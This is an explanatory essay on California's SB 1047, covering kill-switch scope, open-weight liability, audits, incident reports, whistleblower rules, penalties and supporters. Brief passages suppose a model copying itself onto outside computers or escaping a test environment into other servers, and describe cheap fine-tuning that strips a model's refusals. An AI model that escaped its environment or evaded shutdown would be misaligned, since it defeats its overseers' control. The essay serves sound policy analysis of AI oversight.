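The April draft of SB 1047 defined "person" so broadly that, read literally, it required a developer to be able to stop a copy of its model on a stranger's laptop. The drafters probably meant only machines the developer owned or rented, since the definition mentioned computers "remotely provided by agreement". But the wording gave open-weight developers good reason to worry. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, pointed out that developers lose control of a model once a third party downloads it. The Alliance wanted to know how a shutdown switch could work in that case before any such law passed.

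The 5 June draft replaced "person" with the original developer and the operators of computing clusters. That took laptops out of the definition, which still included copies downloaded by customers and hosted by a cloud company. An exception, apparently meant for these copies, excluded a model obtained under a licence that was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and "not subject to separate negotiation". An open licence fits this description because the developer offers it to everybody on the same terms, without negotiation. The draft defined "open-source artificial intelligence model" but did not use the term in the exception, so readers had to infer that the exception applied to open models.

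Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. The committee removed the exception and listed what a shutdown had to stop. Derivatives, which included unmodified copies, counted only if the developer controlled them.

The second item on the committee's list was still "a covered model", with no mention of control. Wiener had told Andreessen Horowitz that the duty applied only to models within the developer's control, and the firm replied on 2 August that the text did not support him. The firm had a fair point about the wording, but the omission had little effect, because a downloaded copy was a derivative by definition and the limit on derivatives already excluded it. The enrolled text resolved the issue by adding "controlled by a developer" to the second item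 as well. It also required developers to be able to stop all of the listed things, where the earlier text had said "any".

The narrowing left a gap that matters to people who worry about misaligned AI. The final definition would not have covered copies outside the developer's control, such as one made by a thief who took the model's parameters or one the model made of itself on outside computers. For those cases the bill relied on other measures, mainly the duty to protect the parameters from theft and the compute provider's shutdown switch.

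### The kill switch and the committee's answer

The California Chamber of Commerce made the best-known version of the objection, and the Assembly committee's staff quoted it at length. The Chamber's coalition argued that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and could be liable for downstream uses they did not control, which would impede open release. It thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. The same complaint appears in nearly the same words in a May coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association.

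The complaint combines a technical fear about what the law would put inside a model with a legal fear about who is liable for what strangers do with it. The committee addressed the technical fear with amendments that allowed developers to put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and the staff assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch". That assurance is clearly correct under the enrolled text, because a company that could cut the power to its own servers and the machines it rented would have met the duty without altering the model.

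Andreessen Horowitz also argued that a kill switch is a security hole, like a back door in encryption, because attackers can use it as easily as regulators. This is a good argument against a switch hidden in published parameters, but the bill did not require one. It is weaker against a control over a company's own data centre, though an attacker who gained that control could still shut down a service that many people rely on.

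The firm also argued that every developer would have to install a switch, because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But the thresholds were amounts of computing and money, and a company about to spend $100 million on computing can usually estimate both. A developer near the thresholds would have had some doubt and might have installed the switch to be safe.

When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September, they still listed kill switches and full shutdown mandates among the bill's faults, although the amended bill required developers only to be able to stop their own training and their own copies of the model.

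### Liability for modified copies

The other half of the complaint still applied, because developers had to take reasonable care that neither the original model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled critical harm, and a stranger's modified copy could be a derivative. Meta, the most prominent publisher of open-weight models, had the most to lose. In June its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener that the bill placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), a news item reposted on an anonymous blog, adds that Sherman's letter said holding developers liable for scenarios they could not prevent would discourage them from keeping their technology open. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban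 open sourcing".

He was right that the bill contained no ban, but a company could still have decided that release was too risky. *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a July 2024 article by a journalist in the newsletter Understanding AI, explains why. Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks and bomb-making, but anyone who downloads one can remove those refusals by fine-tuning it. If Meta also had to give assurance about modified versions, its only safe choice might be not to release the models. Llama 3.1, Meta's biggest model at the time, had taken 3.8×10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, so the worry was about its successors. According to the article, there is a good chance that training will cost more than $100 million but not so much that Meta stops giving its models away. In that case, the bill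 could produce a market in which the strongest models are proprietary and the open ones much weaker. The article also allows that the bill might have little effect if companies learn to train frontier models for less than $100 million.

Small companies feared losing access to open-weight models more than big ones did, since many of them build on models they could not afford to train. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that they feared Meta would close its models to reduce its liability. In a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren argued for monitoring open-weight models for emerging risks and warned that companies might stop releasing models in California.

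In August, the open-source groups Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) raised the same issue in a letter to Wiener, without mentioning shutdown. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI researches and publishes open models, and Hugging Face hosts other people's models. They supported Wiener's goals but objected that developers would have to identify tests giving "reasonable assurance" about models that other people had changed. They wrote that the maker of a word processor cannot give assurance that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note, and that a developer that tried to control its users would have to invade their privacy.

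The comparison helps them less than it seems to. A word processor adds very little to a ransom note, whereas the bill dealt with mass casualties and damage of $500 million, and only where the model had caused or materially enabled them. The bill also excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Understanding AI offers a better comparison, a truck that a bomber fills with fertiliser and diesel fuel. The truck contributes to the bombing, but nobody would ban trucks, because their ordinary uses are worth so much more. A model that helps attackers may likewise help many more people find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

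It is uncertain whether a company could have relied on those benefits in court. The bill forbade "unreasonable" risks, and judges in negligence cases often weigh a risk against the usefulness of the activity that creates it, so a company could at least have made the argument. Understanding AI expects company lawyers to advise against release rather than rely on it.

Some of the bill's supporters accepted that result. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped such releases, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". His argument is sound if the model poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but it does not address the possibility that a developer might hold back a safe model because it could not be sure of persuading a court that the model is safe.

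### A stranger modifies a published model

Suppose a company spends $150 million on computing to train a covered model with 2×10^26 operations, then publishes the parameters. Someone downloads them and spends $5,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals. He runs his version on his own machines and uses its precise instructions to attack the electricity grid, causing $600 million of damage.

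SB 1047 would have required a company, before training a model, to be able to stop the training run and every copy it controlled. A company that could do this would have complied, even if it later published the model's parameters. It would not have had to hide a switch in the published file, trace someone who downloaded it or disable that person's copy. If that person used the model in an attack, the company's own protocol might have required it to stop the versions it hosted, but the downloaded copy would have kept running.

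The compute provider's shutdown duty would not have applied to him either, even if he had rented his machines. That duty began only when a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, and $5,000 buys far less than that.

The attorney general could still have sued the company for failing to take reasonable care. The case would have depended on what the company did before release: whether its tests accounted for cheap fine-tuning, whether it had any safeguard that would still work once the refusals were removed, such as keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. A company that had tested only the unmodified model would have had a weak defense, because researchers had already shown how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. One that had investigated the danger thoroughly and reasonably judged it small could have won, despite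 the damage. The company might also have argued that the stranger's version was not a derivative, because of the apparent drafting mistake over fine-tunes costing less than $10 million.

If the stranger had instead spent more than $10 million and used at least 3×10^25 operations modifying the model, he would have become the developer of a new covered model, with his own shutdown duty. Wiener had promised open-source developers a rule like this so that they would not be liable for heavily modified versions of their models.

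If the company had kept the model on its own servers, it could have watched for suspicious requests, closed the stranger's account or taken the model down. An open-weight developer gives up these options when it publishes the weights, so it must take all its precautions beforehand. The August amendments lightened this burden by requiring reasonable care instead of assurance, but any rule that holds developers responsible for foreseeable misuse will be at least somewhat harder on open-weight developers.

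### A technical control that the law commands

Critics of alignment expect people who fear rogue machines to propose remedies like an off switch. Engineers build it, and under SB 1047 the company would have written the conditions for using it. But a company can remove a voluntary switch, or ignore its own conditions when a shutdown would be expensive. The bill would have made either a breach of state law, and it would also have required a switch at computing providers with no stake in the model. The Chamber's coalition opposed the mandate to the end, although the final version required developers to have a shutdown capability only on machines they already controlled.

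## Audits, state oversight, whistleblowers and penalties

To enforce SB 1047's shutdown requirement and other duties, the attorney general would first have had to learn of a breach from an auditor, the company's own reports, a computing provider's records or an employee. Lawmakers rewrote the rules for each source, along with the penalties, between March and August 2024, and some of the changes made the bill tougher.

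### Audits

The March version of SB 1047 required developers to make sure that their staff followed the safety protocol, partly through audits, with outside auditors "as appropriate", so a company could have audited itself. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that Wiener might authorize or require audits by the government or by accredited third parties. They quoted the Future of Life Institute, which had proposed that the Frontier Model Division, the state office the bill would have created, either audit developers itself or certify independent auditors for developers to hire.

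In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose to require private audits. From 1 January 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before it could use or release a covered model. The Division would have granted auditors accreditation for three years at a time. The staff said the bill created no licensing regime, which was right in the sense that no official would have signed the certificate. But a state-accredited auditor could have held up a release by refusing to sign.

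The Legislature's enrolled text moved the audits forward by two years but no longer let them delay a release. Starting in 2026, a developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that released a model in March 2026 would have needed an audit sometime that year, perhaps months after the release. Under the June draft, it would have needed no audit until 2028, when every new model would have had to wait for its certificate.

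The auditor had to check that the developer complied with all its safety duties, including the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This would have required an outsider to assess the company's judgement as well as its paperwork. The lead auditor had to sign a report that described any breaches, recommended improvements and assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough power to do the job.

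The company would have chosen and paid its own auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts. Much would have depended on the definition of independence, which the bill left to regulations from the Government Operations Agency, an existing state department. Calvin pointed out that these rules would bind auditors, whereas the Division would only have issued guidance. The agency had until 1 January 2027 to write the rules, a year after audits were to begin. In the first year, auditors would have had only "best practices for auditors" to follow, and few existed for AI safety.

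Developers had to give the auditor unredacted documents and publish the resulting report, redacted only on the same limited grounds as the safety protocol. The attorney general could demand the full version. Earlier drafts had companies send their protocols and audit reports to the Division. When Wiener removed the Division in the August amendments, he required companies to publish redacted copies instead, which would have let the public see more documents.

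### Compliance statements and incident reports

For as long as a model remained in commercial or public use, its developer had to send the attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or first used it in a way that triggered the pre-release duties.

The signing officer's statement had to assess the critical harms that the model could reasonably cause or materially enable, and the risk that the safety protocol might fail to prevent them even if the company followed it. It also had to explain how the officer had verified compliance, describe the documents and tests used, and give contact details for any outsiders who had helped. If a disaster followed, the attorney general would already have had a named executive's written assessment of the danger.

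Until August, the officer would have signed under penalty of perjury, so a knowing lie, but not an honest mistake, could have been a crime. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected to "potential criminal liability". In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) also asked lawmakers to remove perjury from the bill as inessential to its purpose. Wiener agreed to remove it and renamed the certification a "statement". The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that some people thought his August changes weakened the bill but improved its chances in the Assembly.

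Tech Policy Press, which tracked the bill, described this amendment as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones. But the enrolled text tied a developer's civil penalties to harm or imminent danger, so a false statement discovered before either arose might have brought the company no penalty under SB 1047. Calvin referred instead to existing law on giving false documents to public agencies, which the bill left in force.

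A developer also had to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened. An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm in one of four ways:

- the model or a derivative acted autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone stole, misused or gained unauthorized access to the model's parameters, or the parameters escaped or the company released them by accident;
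- technical or administrative controls failed critically;
- someone used the model without authorization to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The first item dealt directly with misalignment, and none of the items was limited to released models. If a model had broken out of its isolated environment during an internal test and entered another company's servers, the developer could not have left the incident unreported just because it happened in a test. The developer could have argued that the incident did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million of damage. Whether that argument held would have depended on how capable the model was and what it had reached, and the company would have had three days to decide whether to report.

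Anthropic asked for 15 days instead, saying that in its experience a 72-hour deadline was more likely to distract the people dealing with an incident than to help. The legislature kept the 72 hours in SB 1047, but a year later SB 53 adopted 15 days for most incidents. Anthropic's objection is reasonable because early reports are often wrong, but 15 days is a long time for the authorities not to know that a model's parameters have been stolen.

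The August amendments also reduced what the public would have learned about incidents. Under the earlier text, the Division was to publish incident reports with the companies' names removed, but the enrolled text assigned that job to no one. Reporters might still have requested records under the state's public records law. The bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports held by the attorney general from that law. It did not exempt compliance statements or incident reports, though other exemptions might have applied.

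The developer's duties, including audits and reports, did not apply where they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal government contract. The exception covered only work under the contract, so a company that sold a model to both a federal agency and the public would still have had to meet California's requirements for the public version.

### The Frontier Model Division and its successors

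The Senate committee's staff described the Division as the central government body that would oversee frontier AI in California. The March version placed it within the state's Department of Technology, where it would have reviewed the companies' annual certifications, advised the attorney general on possible violations, issued safety standards and drafted jury instructions. It would also have arranged confidential meetings where developers could compare safety practices without breaching antitrust law. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), the Division in the July version would have issued guidance on which AI events were likely to amount to a state of emergency.

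The Division's influence would have come from its expertise and the standards it wrote, since it could not have sued a company or blocked a release. It would have funded itself through fees, including one for each certification, so the developers it supervised would have covered much of its cost.

In June the Assembly committee gave the Division power to accredit auditors and to change the computing thresholds that made a model "covered". Its staff observed that the Division could now decide who had to obey the bill and how strictly. To keep the Division accountable, the committee moved it to the Government Operations Agency and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint three members, from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one.

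In July, Anthropic asked for the Division to be removed, arguing that it had a broad, vague mandate and no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Wiener removed it on 15 August. Calvin attributed the decision to worries about "excessive institutional overhead" and said that the Division's three most important tasks had gone to the Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and make rules for auditors. The thresholds and audit rules would have been binding, but developers would only have had to consider the guidance. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them. The enrolled text allowed both, although the $100 million minimum limited the effect of lowering them.

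The Board survived and grew to nine members. The agency's regulations and guidance could not take effect without its approval.

| Who appointed them | Members of the final Board |
|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One member each from the open-source community and the AI industry; one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
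| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | Two members of its choice |

Board members had to be free of outside influence and could have no financial interest in a company the Board regulated. This made the industry seat hard to fill, because an employee of a large AI developer would draw a salary from it and usually own its shares. The governor would probably have had to choose someone from a smaller firm or someone who had left the industry. Members could serve for up to eight consecutive years, but whoever had appointed them could dismiss them at any time, which weakened their independence from politicians.

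From the New World, a newsletter that opposed the bill, claimed that Wiener had eliminated the Division "in name only" by renaming it the Board. But the June draft already contained both bodies, with the Board supervising the Division. The newsletter was partly right about the powers, since several of them survived, but the bill lost the staff who would have read the companies' filings every year, published summaries of them and advised the attorney general on violations. Compliance statements would have gone straight to the attorney general's office, which the bill gave no AI specialists.

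Abolishing the Division reduced the state's ability to notice a breach far more than its formal power to punish one. The attorney general could have hired experts, and yearly audits would have made up for some of the loss, but the state would have relied more on auditors paid by the companies.

### Identity checks by computing providers

SB 1047 would have required computing providers to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, much as banks must identify their customers. Providers would have had to record each such customer's identity, contact details, business purpose and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet, and keep the IP addresses the customer used for access. They would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model.

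The March version required a provider to check this information once a year, while the final version required a new check before each such use by a repeat customer. Providers had to keep records of these steps for seven years and show them to the attorney general on request. To protect privacy, providers could let a corporate customer give company contact details instead of an individual's.

Wiener told the Senate committee that the checks would help to prevent misuse by "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". They could also have exposed a developer that secretly trained a covered model without publishing a protocol or filing reports, because the provider's records would have shown who had used that much computing. Providers had no duty to alert the state, however, so the attorney general would have needed some reason to ask for the records. The checks also would not have covered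 a developer that trained models in its own data centres, because it had no provider.

Anthropic asked lawmakers to delete the checks, saying they duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety practices. The legislature kept the checks but removed a separate requirement that developers and computing providers publish uniform prices, which Anthropic and other companies had also objected to.

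### The "Right to Warn" letter and the whistleblower rules

An employee may know about a breach long before an auditor arrives. "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 open letter that the Assembly committee's staff quoted at the start of their analysis, explained why employees might stay silent. News reports the month before had described OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later said it would not enforce those terms.

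The letter's signatories, most of them from OpenAI, argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, the public had few other people to rely on. Confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law did not solve this, because it protects people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public after other channels had failed.

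SB 1047 already included whistleblower protections before the letter appeared. Under the March version, a developer could not prevent an employee from reporting a breach of the bill to the attorney general, or retaliate against one who did. In June, Wiener promised the Assembly committee that he would expand the protections, and the enrolled text addressed several of the letter's complaints.

Employees could report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state workplace law. They needed reasonable cause to believe that the developer had breached its safety duties or that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. The second ground applied "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law", which addressed the letter's point about legal but dangerous conduct. A developer could not use an employment contract to prevent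 such a report.

The second ground also covered models too small for the rest of the bill to apply to. This was hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of a critical harm as one that a covered model or its derivative caused or materially enabled. Read strictly, that definition meant a smaller model could never pose a risk of critical harm. A court would probably have followed the explicit reference to smaller models, since otherwise the reference would have had no effect.

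The definition of "employee" was broader than usual. It included corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing the risk of critical harm. An outside specialist testing whether a model could help someone make bioweapons would have had protection, even as a volunteer. An employee punished for making a report could have asked a court for a temporary order, for instance to stop a dismissal.

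Developers also had to run an internal channel through which employees could anonymously report suspected breaches of the bill or any other law, misleading statements about the safety protocol and failures to tell employees about known risks. The developer had to update the person who made the report on the investigation at least once a month. Every quarter, it had to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors whom the complaint did not implicate, and keep the records for seven years.

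The channel was a compulsory in-house remedy, and the company would have investigated itself. Its main value might have been that directors could hardly have claimed ignorance after a disaster if the warning had appeared in a quarterly file. An employee who distrusted the channel could have gone directly to the state.

Anthropic wanted a narrower whistleblower section, limited to false statements about the safety protocol and failures to follow it. It feared that broad wording would lead to spurious reports that leaked trade secrets. It also asked lawmakers to remove every requirement that mentioned contractors, a term it said might cover hundreds of thousands of people, from data labellers to food vendors. The August amendments partly met the second request. Contractors no longer had to set up their own reporting channels or notify their staff, but their employees working on covered models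 could use the developer's channel, with the same anonymity and protection from retaliation.

SB 1047 would not have protected employees who took concerns to journalists, an option proposed in the letter as a last resort. Instead, the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint or passed it to the governor if they judged that this would serve the public interest. They would have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to endanger the public.

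### Penalties, and action before harm

Under SB 1047, only the attorney general could have sued a developer for breaching the bill's safety duties. The civil penalty for a first harmful violation would have been at most 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to at most 30 per cent for each later violation. A court would have calculated that cost from average cloud prices at the time of training.

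| Computing cost of the model | Maximum for a first harmful violation | Maximum for each later one | Maximum total for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| $500 million | $50 million | $150 million | $350 million |

The bill covered new models only if they cost more than $100 million, so the first row gives roughly the lowest ceilings for a newly trained one. These look small compared with the harms the bill meant to prevent. If a $100 million model caused a $500 million disaster through a single violation, the penalty would have been at most 2 per cent of the damage. But the attorney general could also have sought monetary damages, which the bill did not cap, and punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud. A company would probably have worried more about damages for a serious accident than about the penalty.

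Earlier drafts had based the percentages on the whole cost of developing the model except labor, a larger sum than the cost of computing alone. Neither method depended on the model's number of users or revenue, so a company with a cheap but very popular model would have faced a small penalty. To keep companies from using empty subsidiaries to avoid liability, the bill required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid it and the structure would frustrate recovery.

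A violation counted as harmful if it caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, even if the result fell short of a critical harm. A breach that let a model destroy one customer's files would have qualified, although the penalty might have been much lower than the maximum.

The March version of the bill let the state obtain injunctions, damages or an order to delete a model only in response to harm or imminent danger, but set no such limit on civil penalties. The August amendments limited penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, a restriction close to what Anthropic had asked for, and removed the explicit condition for injunctions. Calvin explained that under general California law, a court would still grant an injunction only against conduct that threatened irreparable injury.

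| Action by the state | Did it need harm or imminent danger? |
|---|---|
| Civil penalty for a developer's breach of its safety duties | Yes |
| Injunction | No harm had to have happened, but general law required a threat of irreparable injury |
| Court declaration that a company broke the law | No |
| Damages | The bill set no condition, but somebody would have had to suffer a loss |
| Penalty for whistleblower violations that also broke the Labor Code | No |
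| Penalty for a computing provider or auditor | No |

A computing provider that failed to check its customers faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The same clause covered auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules. The clause tied the $50,000 limit only to the providers' section, so it is unclear what limit applied to an auditor's first violation. Calvin's summary shows that the clause was meant to treat auditors more strictly if they knowingly misrepresented something important, but it mistakenly cited the developer's duty to publish the audit report. The mistake would have mattered little, because a knowing misrepresentation was already an intentional breach.

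After the August changes, if nobody was hurt, the state could have fined an auditor who recklessly broke its rules but not a developer that never hired an auditor. To get a court to order the audit, the state would have had to persuade the judge that going without one threatened irreparable injury.

Suppose that in March 2026 a covered model escapes from a test environment, and the developer repairs the fault but tells nobody. An engineer reports the escape to the attorney general in June. If the escape was a reportable incident, the company has missed the 72-hour deadline. The attorney general could ask a court to declare the violation and order the company to file its report, and could seek legal costs. The state could not collect a penalty for the failure to report unless that failure put the public in imminent danger. If the company then dismissed the engineer, it could face a penalty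 for retaliation even though the escape had hurt no one.

If the repair was careless and the model escaped again in September, damaging a hospital's computers, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the training cost, but would have to prove that a violation caused the damage. It would be difficult to prove that the unfiled report did, and easier to prove that the careless repair did, if a sensible developer would have done better. The company's silence in March could still count against it, because the court would consider how rigorously it had investigated and documented the risk.

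## Who backed the bill and what they wanted from it

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it or helps write it and then lobbies for it, while the legislator who carries it is its "author". SB 1047 had three sponsors: one was worried mainly about AI catastrophe, another mainly wanted to curb the power of large technology companies, and the third represented young people. Astral Codex Ten credits the three with many of the bill's details and much of its support.

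### The three sponsors

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. In 2023 the center published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, helped write SB 1047, according to The American Prospect. The Action Fund told the Assembly that the state needed "a clear and sensible governance framework" for the most powerful systems, and that the bill would help academics and start-ups compete.

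Economic Security California Action cared more about who makes the decisions. In a release from Wiener's state Senate office, its director, Teri Olle, said it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable" and that the public should decide how critical technology benefits society. Her group also wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the state would have planned under the bill, so that start-ups, researchers and community groups could work on large models. When Newsom vetoed the bill, the group complained in the headline of *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) about the loss of "Accountability of Big Tech". Olle said there that the public was still hoping for self-regulation and voluntary commitments.

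The youth group Encode Justice told the Assembly that the bill would bring essential safeguards for models that did not yet publicly exist but soon would. After the veto, Sunny Gandhi, its vice president of political affairs, complained that young people would have to live with whatever harm AI caused. His statement appears in Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release from the three sponsors. In the same release, Wiener said that companies' voluntary promises are unenforceable and "rarely work out well".

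### The June 2024 register

California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the staff analysis for the 18 June hearing, lists 62 organizations that had taken a position on the bill. Thirty-nine supported it, two would support it if amended, nineteen opposed it, and two opposed it unless amended.

The staff did not sort the supporters by type. Sorted by their main work, they divide roughly as follows.

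| Type of supporter | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training in technical AI safety | 7 | Redwood Research, FAR AI, Apart Research, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars |
| Policy and advocacy on AI risk | 7 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, The Future Society, Gladstone AI |
| Labor, community and political groups | 5 | SEIU California, Indivisible CA StateStrong, Latino Community Foundation |
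| Start-ups, investors and other businesses | 19 | Elicit, Depict.ai, Mythos Ventures |
| Universities | 1 | Chapman University |

The sorting involves some judgement. Economic Security and Encode Justice are in the third row, though Encode could just as easily go in the second. AE Studio, a software company in the fourth row, also does alignment research.

The seven groups in the first row bear most directly on the complaint about alignment. Redwood Research studies how to keep an AI from doing harm even if it is misaligned, and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars trains newcomers to the field. The row also includes a Harvard student group, MIT AI Alignment and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. If technical work on misaligned AI made people content to leave safety to the companies, these groups should have been the least interested in a law. They may have had something to gain, since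 a law that requires tests and audits creates work for people who know how to test models, but that would still be a reason to want outside checks.

SEIU California is the state arm of a large service workers' union, and Indivisible is a network of progressive activists. Neither has much to do with AI research, and the register doesn't list their reasons for supporting the bill. More unions joined later, and the sponsors' release after the veto also names the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food and commercial workers' union, the Iron Workers, the state's labor federation and the National Organization for Women.

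Six of the nineteen opponents were associations of technology companies and five were general business groups. The rest included groups representing advertisers, fuel retailers and land title companies, as well as the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply barriers and warning lights for roadworks. None of these was likely to spend $100 million training a model. Many had probably just signed the California Chamber of Commerce's coalition letter. The Civil Justice Association of California, which campaigns to limit lawsuits, would have had reason to object to new liability for any technology.

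A register shows which organizations had registered a position by a certain date. It counts a one-paragraph letter the same as a year of lobbying, and sponsors ask their friends to sign, so 39 names against 19 is poor evidence of popularity. It can also leave out organizations that took a position. OpenAI, Google and Meta are not listed, although Meta wrote to Wiener against the bill that same month. The Future of Life Institute, which had written to the Senate in support, is also missing. "Support if amended" can cover very different positions, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter shows below.

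### Letters from researchers

On 7 August 2024, four professors wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work that led to today's AI. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell, of Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They feared dangerous weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and said that AI agents acting without human direction would make these risks worse.

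The professors defended the bill partly by listing what it left out. It did not create a licensing regime, require permission to train or release a model, or make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe. They also wrote that it relied "on company self-assessments of risk", a line that critics of in-house fixes could use against the bill. They were probably addressing politicians who had heard that the bill was heavy-handed, because elsewhere in the letter they argued that nobody should rely on voluntary commitments when companies have "massive incentives to do otherwise". They cited Boeing as an example of what happens when regulators let an industry check itself, and they strongly endorsed the bill's whistleblower protections.

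When investors dismissed the risks as science fiction, the professors replied that, if so, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But even a company that thinks a disaster is impossible has to pay for the audits and lawyers.

Leading researchers disagreed about the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, publicly opposed it (The Markup, 2024). Bengio (2024) answered her on 15 August in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, calling the bill a "light touch and measured first step".

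### Letters from inside the companies

Two former OpenAI employees wrote to the same officials on 22 August, a day after OpenAI's opposition became public. William Saunders had led work on interpretability, the attempt to understand what happens inside a model, and Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on policy. Both had also backed the "Right to Warn" letter in June. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and resigned because they had lost trust that it would develop them responsibly.

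They wrote, for example, that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures and had claimed strict security controls despite a major breach. No catastrophe had followed, they argued, but only because nobody had yet built truly dangerous systems, "not because companies have safety processes that could handle truly dangerous systems".

They wanted the bill to require a published safety protocol, protect employees who took concerns to the attorney general, and impose consequences on companies whose misleading statements led to harm. They observed that AI developers, including OpenAI, had already voluntarily agreed to most of the bill's requirements. The main difference, they said, was that the bill would make the companies show they were keeping these commitments. They also disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had obtained. They had quit in protest and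 cannot speak for everyone who stayed, but Saunders had done the kind of technical work that critics say distracts from outside rules, and his time inside the company had convinced him that such rules were necessary.

On 9 September, when the bill was on Newsom's desk, a larger group wrote in a statement that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories, all current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* gives 113 and, citing the San Francisco Standard, says that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta).

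The signatories included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team until a few months earlier. The Conversation's essay against the alignment framing used that team's plan as its example of a remedy carried out entirely inside a company, but Leike was now asking for a law.

The statement asked for tests and safeguards that the companies would carry out and the state could enforce. Its signatories were a small part of workforces that ran to thousands. People with the strongest views are the most likely to sign, while others who agreed may have feared for their jobs, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of opinion inside the companies. Company staff have since gone further. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July 2026 statement that asked the US government to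 help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Senior executives were among those who signed.

The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 24 September that the Hollywood actors Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda and Joseph Gordon-Levitt had signed a letter supporting the bill. The sponsors later counted more than 180 artists among its supporters.

### Why the polls disagreed

Both sides paid for or promoted polls, in which support for much the same bill ranged from 28 to 82 per cent.

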